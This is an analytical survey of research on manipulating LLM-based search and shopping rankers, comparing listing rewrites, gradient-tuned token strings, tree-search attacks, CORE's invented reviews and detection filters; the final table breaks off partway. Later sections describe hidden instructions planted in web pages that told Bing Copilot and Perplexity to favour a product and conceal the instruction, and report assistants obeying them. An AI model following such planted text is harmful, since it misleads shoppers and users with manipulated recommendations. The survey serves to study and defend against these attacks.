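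Of the 60 combinations of ten methods and six domains (the paper's text counts 54), only three produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o-mini answering. The summary helped by 0.36 places in retail and 0.24 in video games, and the combined method helped by 0.18 in retail. No method helped with question answering, and none helped with Haiku. Even the best result varied widely between listings, as the summary moved 26% of retail listings up, moved 13% down and left 61% where they were.

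The significance test covered only improvements, so it could not detect harm, but average rankings fell in many cases. On GPT-4o-mini, adding statistics lowered a page by an average of 0.53 places for web questions and 0.80 for debates. On Haiku, all ten methods lowered retail listings, by averages of 0.29 to 0.82 places.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2023 results to the different measures used, since a page can fill more of an answer without the model citing it any earlier. They add that the earlier scores also fell once adjusted for position, but this misreads the 2023 results. The adjustment lowers the score for quotations slightly, from 27.8 to 27.2, and every style except keyword stuffing stays above the unedited baseline.

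A third set of results helps separate the possible causes. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried the same styles on the 2023 question set and again measured the share of the answer, but they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write the answers and took the pages from a different web collection.

| Rewriting style | Aggarwal and colleagues: change in share of answer (GPT-3.5) | Wu and colleagues: change in share of answer (Gemini) | Puerto and colleagues: places gained on web questions (GPT-4o-mini) |
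|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | +41% | +19% | 0.00 |
| Add statistics | +31% | +2% | −0.53 |
| More fluent | +28% | +22% | +0.03 |
| Cite sources | +27% | +10% | +0.03 |
| Simpler language | +14% | +8% | +0.02 |
| More authoritative | +10% | +14% | −0.04 |
| Stuff with keywords | −8% | −7% | Not tested |

With a newer model and other pages, quotations lose about half their effect and statistics lose almost all of it, while the effect of fluency holds up fairly well. The measure therefore can't fully explain the disagreement, though it probably explains some of it, because the citation order barely changed for most styles. A producer who filled a site with statistics after reading the 2023 paper would have been following advice that depended on one model.

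### Position in the model's input

Puerto and colleagues also tried moving documents instead of rewriting them. On GPT-4o-mini, placing a randomly chosen retail listing first in the model's input raised it by an average of 2.77 places, nearly eight times as much as the best rewrite. Placing it second raised it by 1.78 places, third by 0.67, and fourth by almost nothing. First position also helped in the other five domains, by between 0.70 and 1.89 places. Haiku showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

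The researchers put the document at the top themselves, which the paper labels "SEO". The paper concludes that traditional search optimisation matters more than writing for the model, but the experiment measured only the benefit of a better position, not how much work it takes to get one. The model's recommendations also depended more on the order of the listings than on anything in their text, which is a weakness because the order carried no information about the listings in this experiment.

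With their two best methods, the researchers then increased the number of adopters from one listing in ten to all ten. The average gain per adopter shrank steadily and approached zero. Part of this is arithmetic. If the listings share a fixed set of places, one can rise only when another falls, so the average gain must be zero once everyone has adopted, however strongly the method influences the model. The four identical sellers who all polished their listings were in the same position. What the experiment adds is that early adopters do gain something, at least in retail and video games, which gives the others a reason to follow. (It changes the number of adopters but doesn't let anyone respond to a rival, as experiments with repeated rewriting do.)

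### Fifteen ways to write a listing

*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) focuses on shopping. The latest version of its test set has 13,746 requests that began as posts on a Reddit forum about durable products. The requests average 59 words and mention details such as budgets and past disappointments. A search over 17 million Amazon products supplies ten listings for each request. In a check of 150 requests, human raters judged about nine of the ten listings relevant.

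Five language models act as shopping assistants: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2. Each ranks the ten listings, then ranks them again after a model rewrites one of them, chosen at random. The rewriting model isn't given the shopper's request, because a real seller wouldn't have it. The result is the average number of places the rewritten listing gains over 2,000 requests.

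The researchers first asked a chatbot, in one sentence, to make the description rank higher, as a busy seller might. The results depended heavily on the chatbot. Averaged across the five engines, rewrites by GPT-5 gained 0.56 places and rewrites by Claude gained 0.57. The *normalised rank gain*, which is the number of places gained divided by the nine places between last and first, was about 0.06 for both. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites lowered the ranking on every engine, by 0.36 places on average. C-SEO Bench used GPT-4o-mini for all its rewriting, so some of that study's poor results may be due to weak rewrites rather than to writing having no effect on the engines.

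Of fifteen hand-written sets of instructions, all carried out by GPT-4.1, only four matched or beat the one-sentence request to the same model, and the best gained 0.14 places. Rewriting the listing in an authoritative tone lost 0.64 places on average, and an advertising style lost 1.82. Turning it into a short story, which the researchers included because they expected it to fail, lost 4.36.

Changes in description length had essentially no correlation with changes in rank. GPT-5 shortened listings by about 14 words on average and did well, while GPT-4.1 added about 170 and did not. Bullet points improved rank by about a quarter of a place.

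### An optimiser and its one strategy

Bagga and colleagues then automated the search for better instructions. GPT-4.1 rewrote a batch of 100 listings under the current instructions, and four engines ranked the results. A second copy of GPT-4.1 read the scores of every version of the instructions so far, with the engines' names removed, and wrote a new version meant to raise the score on the worst engine without lowering it on the best. After two rounds of ten batches, the researchers kept the version that scored highest on separate validation data. They ran this process from each of the fifteen starting points and reserved GPT-5 and Claude for testing.

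Of the 75 combinations of starting point and engine, 63 improved. The fifteen sets of instructions also became more similar. Nearly all ended up requiring a summary at the top, headings and bullet points, the words shoppers use, typical uses of the product, answers to likely questions, and no invented facts. Bagga and colleagues call this a shared, transferable strategy. However, GPT-4.1 wrote every revision, so the similarity may partly reflect that model's tendencies in writing listings.

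The improvements also mostly made up for starting instructions that had lowered the listings' rankings. Optimising the storytelling instructions raised listings by about four places but still left them below the originals on four of the five engines. On GPT-5, only four of the fifteen optimised versions beat the original listings, the best by 0.11 places with a standard error of 0.07. Averaged over all five engines, the most successful optimised instructions gained 0.29 places, about half what a seller gained with a one-sentence prompt to GPT-5 or Claude.

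Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites, all made with one optimised set of instructions, against the originals and gave them an average of 91 out of 100 for faithfulness. They deducted points mostly for conventional sales language, such as calling a flip-flop comfortable and stylish. Some additions in the paper's examples go further. One original listing describes a pair of insoles as shock-absorbing and available in sizes 6 to 10. In the rewrite, the pair "minimizes impact on feet, knees, and lower back" and has a "Universal Fit". Sellers can add such claims for free, and the ranker cannot check them.

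### Telling the engine to flag questionable content

As a simple defence against manipulation, the ranking prompt in E-GEO instructs the engine to put listings with misleading, manipulative or unrealistic claims at or near the bottom and to list them as questionable. Bagga and colleagues tested this defence with fourteen kinds of manipulative rewriting, from fake awards to direct demands for first place. They found that rewrites flagged more often by engines also tended to lose more places. They conclude that with this defence, gains come from better content rather than manipulation.

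The prompt tells the engine to flag and penalise the same listings, which partly accounts for the relationship between flags and lost places. All five engines received the penalty clause in every ranking, so these results don't isolate its effect on the rankings. The clause may also explain why some of the honest styles did badly. The instructions for the authoritative style suggested phrases such as "we guarantee", and the prompt tells the engine to penalise exaggerated guarantees.

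GPT-5 and Claude resisted most of the attacks, but the other engines were less reliable. Invented statistics moved a listing down 3.27 places on GPT-5 but up 1.70 on DeepSeek and 1.75 on Llama, even though DeepSeek and Llama each flagged about 60% of the altered listings. Hiding commands to the model in a listing moved it up 3.40 places on Llama, which flagged only 21% of these listings. An attack that only imitated the style language models are thought to prefer moved listings up on all five engines, by 0.41 to 1.01 places, and the engines flagged 3% to 18% of them. On most engines, that gain was larger than the best optimised instructions produced without manipulation.

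The researchers also used their optimiser to look for rewrites that would rank well and avoid the flag. When it started from extreme superlatives, for example, it reduced flag rates from 100% to below 8% and turned a loss of 4.14 places on GPT-5 into a gain of 0.52. Its final instructions specified a neutral tone and no exaggeration. This is only weak evidence that honest writing is the best strategy available, because the optimiser may have missed manipulations that work. When it started from the imitation attack, which already ranked well and drew few flags, it made the results worse on every engine.

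### Learning an engine's preferences

Wu and colleagues tried to discover what engines favour by comparing pages that did well with pages that did badly. Their system, AutoGEO, takes each question's answer and finds the two candidate pages whose visibility differs most. A language model explains the difference, and another step reduces the explanation to short insights. A third merges the insights from thousands of questions into candidate rules, working through them in manageable chunks, and a filter removes vague or spurious ones. A language model can then rewrite any page to follow the rules. (The researchers also used them as a reward for training a small writer model.)

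The rules start out as correlations, so a feature that winning pages share may not be what made them win. The rewriting experiments test directly whether it was. On Gemini, following any single rule raised visibility, and following all of them worked best. Common rules included covering a topic comprehensively. Rule sets for different engines overlapped by about 80% on the same research questions, but the rules for shopping questions overlapped by only 35% to 40% with those for the other two question sets. The shopping rules favoured step-by-step guidance, while the rules for research questions favoured explanations of causes.

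The gains were much larger than those from the older styles. On Gemini, a rewritten page's share of the answer rose from 20% to 44% for research questions and from 18% to 34% for shopping questions. On Claude 3 Haiku, its share for shopping questions rose only from 21% to 23%.

Wu and colleagues say that these gains leave the engine's usefulness intact, and they deserve credit for checking, which earlier work on rewriting seldom did. They measured the answers in three ways:

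- *Relevance* is how many key points of a reference answer the engine's answer covers or contradicts. Only the research questions had reference answers.
- *Faithfulness* consists of precision and recall. In work on citations, precision usually means the share of citations that support the sentences they are attached to, and recall the share of sentences that have such support.
- *Quality* consists of scores for clarity and insight.

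The claim of "no harm" is roughly true on average but false for at least one engine on one kind of question. It holds up well on Gemini, where coverage of key points rose from 40.3% to 42.4% and precision from 96.1% to 97.0%. On Claude, precision fell from 96.5% to 85.0% for research questions. If precision has its usual meaning here, unsupported citations rose from under 4 in 100 to 15 in 100. Precision also fell on the 2023 question set, from 83.5% to 78.8%, but rose by more than 22 points for shopping.

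The measures also miss the harm that matters most here. A faithfulness score compares an answer with the pages it cites, so an answer that repeats a false claim added to a cited page still counts as perfectly faithful. Reference answers could catch some of these errors, but the shopping questions had no reference answers, and the experiments didn't test whether the recommended product suited the buyer. They also rewrote only one page in five, so the answer could still draw on accurate information from the other four.

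### Pages that never get cited

Measures of a page's share of an answer combine whether the engine cites the page and how much it uses the page once cited. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*. In their experiments, engines did not cite 43% of pages on the right topic. To find out why, the researchers formed 949 pairs of pages, one cited and one not, that a search had returned for the same question. A language model diagnosed each failure, and three annotators who checked 100 of the diagnoses agreed with 84% of them.

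In 65.5% of cases, the uncited page lacked the information needed to answer the question. For example, a page might give British tax deadlines when the question was about American ones. Technical faults, such as text that appears only after a script has run, accounted for 23.6% of cases. Causes outside the page, such as a preference for a better-known source, accounted for 5.5%, and poor presentation of relevant information for only 5.4%.

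This would explain why so many rewriting styles achieve so little, since most of them work on presentation, and a change of tone won't make a page on British tax useful to an American. The method somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because it assigns each page to the earliest stage at which it fails, and a page with the wrong information may also be badly written.

Tian and colleagues built an agent, AgentGEO, that compares an uncited page with a cited rival to diagnose the problem, chooses a repair to match, tests the page again and repeats if necessary. It raised citation rates by 15% to 40% in relative terms while changing about 5% of a page's content, compared with 25% for the usual rewriting methods. Some pages stayed uncited whatever the agent did, because a dominant competitor already had the citation.

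They also object to testing a rewrite on the question that guided it, since the rewrite may succeed by matching that question's wording. They pair each of the 204 pages in their test set with many questions that differ in purpose and phrasing, and hold some questions back for the final test. E-GEO handles the same problem by hiding the request from the rewriter.

### What a fixed list of candidates hides

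Experiments that change one document show that a given model, choosing among given rivals, treats the same product differently when its description changes. This establishes that the proxy score responds to presentation, but not that users are worse off, because a rewrite may correct an earlier mistake as easily as cause a new one. To tell the two apart, researchers would need an independent measure of which product is better, and neither shopping study has one. Bagga and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rank doesn't show that shoppers are more satisfied.

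Holding the candidates fixed also removes the search step. Aggarwal and colleagues always supplied the same five Google results, and E-GEO stores its ten listings in advance. In a working system, the words on a page affect whether the search returns it. Suppose the search returns a listing for 40 of every 100 relevant questions, and the listing gets a 20% share of each of those answers. Its average share over all 100 questions is 8%. A rewrite that raises the 20% share to 28% counts as a 40% gain when the candidates are fixed. But if the new wording matches fewer searches and the listing is returned for only 25 questions, its average share falls to 7%.

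The experiments can also underestimate a technique that makes a listing appear in more searches. Keyword stuffing reduced pages' share by about 8% in the 2023 experiments, which would lower a listing's share from 20% to 18.4%. If the extra keywords made the search return the listing for 50 questions out of 100 instead of 40, its average share across all 100 would still rise from 8% to 9.2%, and a technique that looks useless in the experiment would help. The listing's figures are invented, but the large effect of input position suggests that the search step matters a lot. In a system that gives the model search results in ranked order, a rewrite that moved a listing from fourth to first could matter more through that change in rank than through any persuasive effect of the new text.

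## How rewriting, automated search and token attacks compare

Besides rewriting a listing, a seller can use a program that tries adding different texts to it, has a language model rank the products each time, and keeps the text that gets the listing the highest rank. Someone with a copy of the model's weights can calculate which words would raise the listing's rank. In 2024, researchers applied both techniques to product rankings and reported larger gains than most rewriting experiments had. But each team chose its own products, models and measures, so their results don't show whether these attacks are stronger than rewriting or were just tested under easier conditions.

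### Strings tuned with a model's gradients

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Meta's Llama-2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and a shopper's request for an affordable one. One machine cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it. The researchers added a string of placeholder *tokens* (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) to its listing, then changed the string to make the model more likely to begin its answer by listing that machine first. Because they had the model's weights, they could compute *gradients*, which estimate how much each possible replacement would raise that probability. At each step, they picked a position in the string and swapped in one of the most promising tokens. After 100 steps, the model listed the $199 machine first.

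The finished string is gibberish, and it doesn't always work. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the ten machines before each of 200 tests, a string tuned on one fixed order raised the promoted machine's rank in about 40% of the tests and left it unchanged in nearly all the others. A string tuned the same way for an $89 machine that usually came second lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the list during tuning made the strings much more reliable.

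A filter can catch gibberish by measuring *perplexity*, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. Later methods therefore look for strings that also read well. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, minimise

50 × ranking penalty + 1 × fluency penalty + 5 × banned-phrase penalty.

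The ranking penalty is low when the model is likely to put the product first, and the fluency penalty is low when the text resembles what the model would write. The last term discourages giveaway phrases such as "top pick". The method runs for 2,000 steps and adds random noise that shrinks over time, so it doesn't settle too early on a poor string.

RAF ("Rank Anything First"), introduced by Xing, Li and colleagues in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), builds its string one token at a time. It uses gradients to shortlist 512 candidates for the next token, then scores each of them exactly. The method gives readability more weight when the model is confident about which token should follow, and concentrates on rank when many tokens would fit.

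### Search that learns from the ranking

Outsiders can't compute gradients for most commercial models, but they can submit text and see how it ranks. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, adapted tree search, a method other researchers had used to get forbidden content out of chatbots. An attacking model writes several additions to a product's page, the ranker ranks the page with each one, and the attacking model then writes variations on the most successful. The first of *n* products named in an answer gets *n* points, and a product the answer omits gets none. The attack tries to raise the product's average score over many random orders of the pages. They used real manufacturers' pages, eight to a list, and found that the additions also worked on a live search engine.

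CORE, the method in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), works in a similar way. A model first writes an argument for the desired order. The program appends it to the target's listing, asks a commercial model to rank the products, and compares the result with the desired order. It revises the text until the two orders are similar enough or it runs out of attempts. The text is either a shopper's reasoning or an invented review in which a customer describes buying the product and comparing it with the alternatives.

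Plain rewriting, the third family, uses one general instruction such as "add quotations" and gets no feedback from the ranker. The boundary isn't sharp, because the optimiser in E-GEO also learned from ranks. But it searched for instructions that would suit any listing, while attacks in the other two families tune a text for one product among particular rivals.

### Fifteen methods under the same conditions

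Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, tested fifteen methods together. They included the three gradient methods, tree search, the ten rewriting styles that Puerto and colleagues had tested, and a single unguided attempt by a language model to write something persuasive. (Aggarwal and colleagues gave their 2023 question set almost the same name, GEO-bench, but the two are unrelated.)

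The test has 729 targets in 83 lists of seven to ten items, most of them products. Each item in turn is the target, while the others in its list keep their original text. The researchers give the ranker each list in ten random orders, with and without the edit, and record the target's median rank. The main ranker is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and three other language models then rank the same texts. These are Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral 7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

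The results are again normalised rank gains. For example, a listing that moves from seventh to fourth in a list of ten gains three of nine possible places, or 0.33. The highest possible average in this test is 0.5, because each of the ten items takes a turn as the target, which makes the average starting rank 5.5. A method that won first place every time would therefore gain an average of 4.5 of the nine places.

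| Method | Gain on Llama | Targets moved to first place on Llama | Gain on Qwen | Gain on Mistral | Gain on GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.179 | 24% | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 |
| Rewrite: all styles combined | 0.125 | 22% | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 |
| Rewrite: quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.071 |
| Rewrite: citations | 0.098 | 12% | 0.144 | 0.172 | 0.070 |
| Rewrite: statistics | 0.090 | 10% | 0.106 | 0.149 | 0.048 |
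| Rewrite: authoritative | 0.083 | 9% | 0.075 | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| Rewrite: summary at the top | 0.079 | 15% | 0.085 | 0.146 | 0.079 |
| One unguided attempt | 0.053 | 7% | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 10% | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 6% | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's string | 0.013 | 0% | 0.009 | 0.019 | −0.002 |

Tree search gains about 1.6 places in a list of ten, the six best rewrites gain 0.7 to 1.1, and the gradient strings gain 0.1 to 0.3. Nimase and colleagues compared 276 pairs of method variants, and after correction for that many comparisons, tree search's lead over the best rewrite isn't statistically significant. On GPT-4o-mini the two practically tie.

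The figures for two of the gradient methods are also hard to compare with the rest. Kumar and Lakkaraju's software produced valid strings for only 30 targets, all from one of the five collections of lists, and no method gained more than 0.063 there. Tree search gained 0.05 on the same targets, so the gap between the two methods is much smaller than it appears in the table. RAF gained 0.18 on the largest collection but lost ground on two others, and the table gives each collection equal weight. Weighting each target equally instead raises RAF's average from 0.026 to 0.097, which is above the summary style but still below tree search and the other five rewrites.

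For rewriting, the results partly agree with those of Puerto and colleagues, who found that most styles had no effect. Fluent, simple, technical and unusual wording gained at most 0.03 on any of the four language models. On items from Puerto and colleagues' own collection, the two best styles were again the combined improvement and the summary. But quotations, citations and statistics helped on all four models here, though they hadn't in the earlier study. This may be partly because GEO-BENCH's requests only name a type of product and many of its descriptions are very short, so an added quotation makes up more of the information available to the ranker.

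The authoritative style lowered rankings in E-GEO but raised them in the study by Nimase and colleagues. Their version left out the style's usual request for guarantees, and E-GEO's ranking prompt had included a specific instruction to penalise guarantees.

They call rewriting "white-hat", a search engine optimisation term for methods that follow the rules. The label describes the technique and doesn't show that the text is true, since they didn't check whether the added statistics and quotations were real. One of the authoritative rewrites describes its product as "the ultimate choice".

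They also scored the texts with a *cross-encoder*, a smaller model that rates how well each item matches the request, one item at a time. The methods that worked best were largely the same across the language models, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but the cross-encoder's correlations with the language models were only 0.17 to 0.59. Quotations lowered an item's rank on the cross-encoder by 0.103, while the summary raised it by 0.288. Search systems often use models of this kind to choose which items to pass to a language model. In such a system, a quotation that would help a listing in the final ranking could keep it from reaching that stage.

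### Why access to the weights didn't help

In this test, the gradient methods came last even though they had the most access, including the ranker's weights. They did worse than rewrites whose author had never seen the ranker.

A gradient attack raises the probability of one answer to one input. The string is tuned only alongside the other words in that input, so it may work partly because of their exact wording. Each gradient method in GEO-BENCH tuned its string with the prompt that came with its software, because an attacker who has a model's weights still doesn't know what instructions a shopping site gives the model. RAF's prompt even calls for a different kind of answer, a machine-readable list. All three methods shuffled the products during tuning, so product order can't be the reason they did badly.

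Tree search had no access to the model's weights, but it tested every candidate text with the prompt that the researchers later used for scoring. The gradient attack was tuned on a different prompt, which partly explains the gap, so the comparison doesn't show that gradients are useless. Nimase and colleagues acknowledge that the direct test would be a gradient attack tuned on the deployed prompt, which they didn't run.

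A *chat template* is the set of special markers that separates the operator's instructions from the user's message in a language model's input. StealthRank's software used the Llama 2 template with Llama 3.1, and the researchers corrected this before tuning new strings. The correction brought the tuning conditions closer to the test conditions, yet the new strings gained only 0.031, compared with 0.051 for the old ones. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests that the mismatched template wasn't what limited the method's gains.

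The evidence for feedback is stronger. The same 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.053 with single unguided attempts and 0.179 with tree search, which used feedback from an average of 74 rankings per target. A 14-billion-parameter model did no better with either method. Tree search took about 300 GPU hours, compared with 430 for StealthRank and 400 for RAF.

The texts from the search kept most of their effect on Qwen and Mistral, which were not used in the search, although all the rankers got the same instructions. A seller might therefore be able to run the search on their own computer with a small free model, but they wouldn't have the operator's prompt. Testing on the live service would solve that, but the service has to fetch the changed page before each test, so 74 attempts would be slow.

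### The same texts, scored twice

Tang and colleagues reported that StealthRank brought products to an average rank of 1.46 in lists of ten on Llama 3.1 8B. Xing and colleagues retested the method on the same model and the same source of products, and got average ranks of 5.20 for cameras, 6.68 for books and 7.34 for coffee machines. They put the rank without any attack at about 5.5, so StealthRank seems to have barely helped cameras and may have harmed the other two. RAF's averages were between 3.26 and 4.43. Xing and colleagues say that earlier evaluations always put the target last in the ranker's input, but Tang and colleagues' paper describes a random position.

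In a cleaner test, Nimase and colleagues took the texts that StealthRank's released software had produced and scored, and rescored them on the same model under their own protocol. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. On Kumar and Lakkaraju's product lists, it fell from 0.43 to 0.03, or from nearly four places to about a quarter of a place.

The two evaluation scripts differ in the chat template, the format of the product list, the wording of the request and the use of a median over ten orders. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Xiyang Hu co-wrote the StealthRank, RAF and GEO-BENCH papers, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the low score.

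A fivefold difference between scripts is larger than most differences between methods in this literature, so a gain measured with one script is weak evidence of the gain with another. A producer who relies on a tuned string could also lose most of the benefit whenever the operator rewords its prompt.

### What filters catch

Nimase and colleagues tried three kinds of filter. A keyword filter flags any description that contains one of 24 words or 54 phrases, including "best" and "top choice". A perplexity filter flags text that is much less predictable than the original. For the third, they asked an LLM judge, Qwen2.5 14B, whether any of the text in each description was there to sway a ranker rather than help shoppers.

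Measuring perplexity helps detect only the strings produced by gradient-based attacks. StealthRank raised a description's perplexity to 4.3 times the original, and Kumar and Lakkaraju's method raised it to 9 times. The texts from tree search and the six best rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals, because language models can easily predict text written by other language models.

By AUROC, the judge does much better. AUROC is the probability that a filter scores a random edited text higher than a random original, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge's AUROC was 0.91 for the combined rewrite and at least 0.72 for every method in the next table. But a working filter needs a cut-off, and a low one would flag too many unedited listings.

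An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the judge gives 90 of 100 original listings a score of 0.1 and the other ten, which were full of sales talk before any editing, a score of 0.8. Of 100 edited listings, 30 get 0.9 and 70 get 0.5. The AUROC is 0.93, because the edited listing scores higher in 93% of all pairs of one edited and one original listing. But if the operator will accept false alarms on at most 6% of originals, the cut-off has to be above 0.8, and the filter catches only 30 of the 100 edited listings.

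The judge's real results were similar. At a cut-off that flags 6% of original descriptions, it flagged 31% of the combined rewrites. The table shows how much of each method's gain remains after the operator replaces every flagged edit with the original text. The last column uses both filters, which together flag 10% of original descriptions.

| Method | Judge's AUROC | Edits the judge flags | Gain before filtering | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after keywords | Gain left after both |
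|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Llama attacker | 0.95 | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, Qwen attacker | 0.88 | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| All styles combined | 0.91 | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Quotations | 0.98 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Statistics | 0.96 | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative | 0.72 | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
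| Summary at the top | 0.83 | 18% | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| StealthRank | 1.00 | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |

The judge removed nearly a third of the combined rewrites but only about an eighth of their gain, because most of those it caught hadn't raised the product's rank. More than 90% of the combined rewrites that reached first place got past it. The keyword filter caught 74% of the combined rewrites but only 19% of those with added statistics, so the two filters work better together. Even with both filters, tree search with Qwen as the attacker kept nearly half its gain.

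A 6% false-alarm rate also produces many false alarms in a large catalogue. If 10,000 of a marketplace's million listings carried tree-search text from the Qwen attacker, the judge would flag about 2,200 of those and 59,400 others. Some of the 59,400 flags might be justified, since the original descriptions often come from people trying to sell something, and the study counts any flag on an original as an error. Cut-offs also don't carry over well between catalogues. When the researchers set one to flag 5% of originals in four of their collections, it flagged 43% of originals in the fifth.

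These detection rates may be too optimistic, because none of the methods tried to avoid the judge. E-GEO's optimiser shows that a search can learn to evade a filter when it is given the filter's verdicts. The study that measured the detection rates also used only one judge with one prompt, and no human readers. Jin and colleagues asked 20 people to read product texts and identify the manipulated ones. The readers suspected 98.5% of the gradient strings and 62% of the reasoning texts, but only 18% of the invented reviews, not much more than the 12% of unaltered listings they suspected by mistake.

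### Larger claims about commercial models

GEO-BENCH's rankers are small or old models, all far weaker than the strongest now in use. In E-GEO, most manipulations failed on GPT-5 and Claude, but manipulation often worked on weaker engines. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest of GEO-BENCH's four language models to influence. These results suggest that larger models might be even harder to manipulate.

CORE's results suggest the opposite. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 on Amazon products in 15 categories. With the best version of their text, the target reached first place 80.3% of the time and the top five 91.4%. The first-place rate isn't directly comparable to the 24% of targets that tree search moved to first place, because the two figures measure different things.

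CORE's target is always the last of the ten products that Amazon's search returned, whereas GEO-BENCH uses every item as a target and shuffles the list. CORE also measures where a product ends up rather than how far it moved. A method that always put its target first would score 100% on CORE's measure. In GEO-BENCH, its average gain would be about 0.5, and it would move about 91% of targets to first place, because the other 9% are already there.

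CORE's baseline is odd too. Without added text, the target never reached the top five in any category or on any model. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the models mostly keeping the order in which they receive the products. If so, moving a random listing to the top of a list of ten should raise its rank by about 4.5 places on average, but Puerto and colleagues measured a gain of 2.77 on GPT-4o-mini. The zero baseline needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on the gains measured against it.

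Jin and colleagues also tested the older methods on home and kitchen products. On GPT-4o, tree search put the target first 34% of the time, StealthRank 42% and RAF 44%, compared with 81% for CORE's reasoning text. In GEO-BENCH, tree search had easily beaten both gradient methods. One likely reason for the reversal is that Jin and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to help write the older methods' texts, then transferred them to the commercial models. Tree search therefore had no feedback from the system under test, while CORE did. If that explains the reversal, both studies suggest that such feedback makes an attack stronger.

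Both studies mostly test one seller cheating while its competitors do nothing. In a smaller experiment, Jin and colleagues had three products compete, one with a gradient string, one with a reasoning text and one with an invented review. The product with the review ranked first more than 70% of the time when it was at the top of the model's input, but less than a third of the time when it was at the bottom and the product with the reasoning text was at the top.

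## Tests on live assistants and tool-using models

A live assistant runs its own searches, follows instructions that outsiders can't read, and may change from one week to the next. Testers also have to put test pages on the public web, where other people may find them. 404 Media describes a team that changed AI answers by adding promotional sentences to Reddit comments, but kept the altered comments off the live web because it considered publishing them "ethically unacceptable". Others have tested live assistants with invented products, which limits the harm.

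### Invented cameras on Bing

In 2024, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested two live assistants, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025). They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets on their laboratory's website and asked the assistants for recommendations. Some pages contained a hidden instruction, sometimes in tiny white text, telling the assistant to favour that page's product and not to mention the instruction.

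In one test, Bing chose among invented cameras and real ones from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. A hidden instruction raised the rate at which Bing recommended an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, about the same as the rate for real cameras (57.9%). The rates can add up to more than 100% because Bing can recommend several cameras in one answer.

The paper labels the two rates "before attack" and "after attack", which may be misleading. According to the appendix, both rates come from a test that mixed invented cameras with and without instructions. The 34.0% therefore seems to describe cameras without instructions that were competing against cameras with them, which would explain why the rate for real cameras is exactly 57.9% in both columns. If so, the rate before any attack could have been higher than 34.0%, because an instruction on one page also lowers the rates for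 the others.

A test with only invented cameras shows this second effect. Without an attack, Bing always recommended both camera A and camera B. After an instruction was added to A's page, Bing recommended A 2.5 times as often as B. A's rate was already 100%, so B's must have fallen. If A's stayed at 100%, B's fell to 40%, and a buyer who picks at random from the recommended cameras would buy A 80% of the time instead of 50%.

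An instruction can promote a product from someone else's page. The researchers gave one invented news site an instruction telling the assistant to cite only a different outlet. On Bing this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. In 80% of the successes, though, Bing didn't mention the page with the instruction. The instruction worked best when it was on the last page Bing read, whereas in the experiments by Puerto and colleagues, a listing gained most from being first.

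### Queries that named the test site

The test pages ranked too low to appear for an ordinary question about cameras, so Nestaas and colleagues named the products in their requests and told the assistant to look for them on the laboratory's site. Real shoppers don't do this, and the researchers acknowledge that it may bias the results.

The main consequence of naming the site is that the tests leave out the search step, as do the experiments with fixed lists of candidates. Naming it might also make the assistant treat the site's products as ones the user already takes seriously, but that would raise the rate whether or not there was an attack.

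In another test, the researchers added an instruction to the footnote of their laboratory's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. They then asked assistants about the laboratory without naming a page to search. Bing repeated this claim in all five trials. Three models used through Perplexity repeated it in all 23 trials in which they read the page. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, cited the laboratory's official website in five of its seven answers, but in four of those five it did so only to warn that the site couldn't be trusted.

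This shows that the attack doesn't depend on an artificial request. But few sources compete to answer a question about one laboratory, so it doesn't show that a new camera page could reach shoppers who ask for "the best camera". A page may still get into the assistant's input more easily than onto the first page of search results. When the researchers asked Bing about popular topics from 2023, half of its searches included a page ranked below tenth in Bing's ordinary index.

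### When all the sellers attack

Nestaas and colleagues looked for a prisoner's dilemma like that of the four identical sellers. They asked for a recommendation among four invented products and raised the number of pages containing an instruction from zero to four. Their charts show the following changes in the recommendation rate, in percentage points.

| Assistant | First page to attack | Second | Third | Final figure |
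|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 0 | +32 | +28 | −16 |
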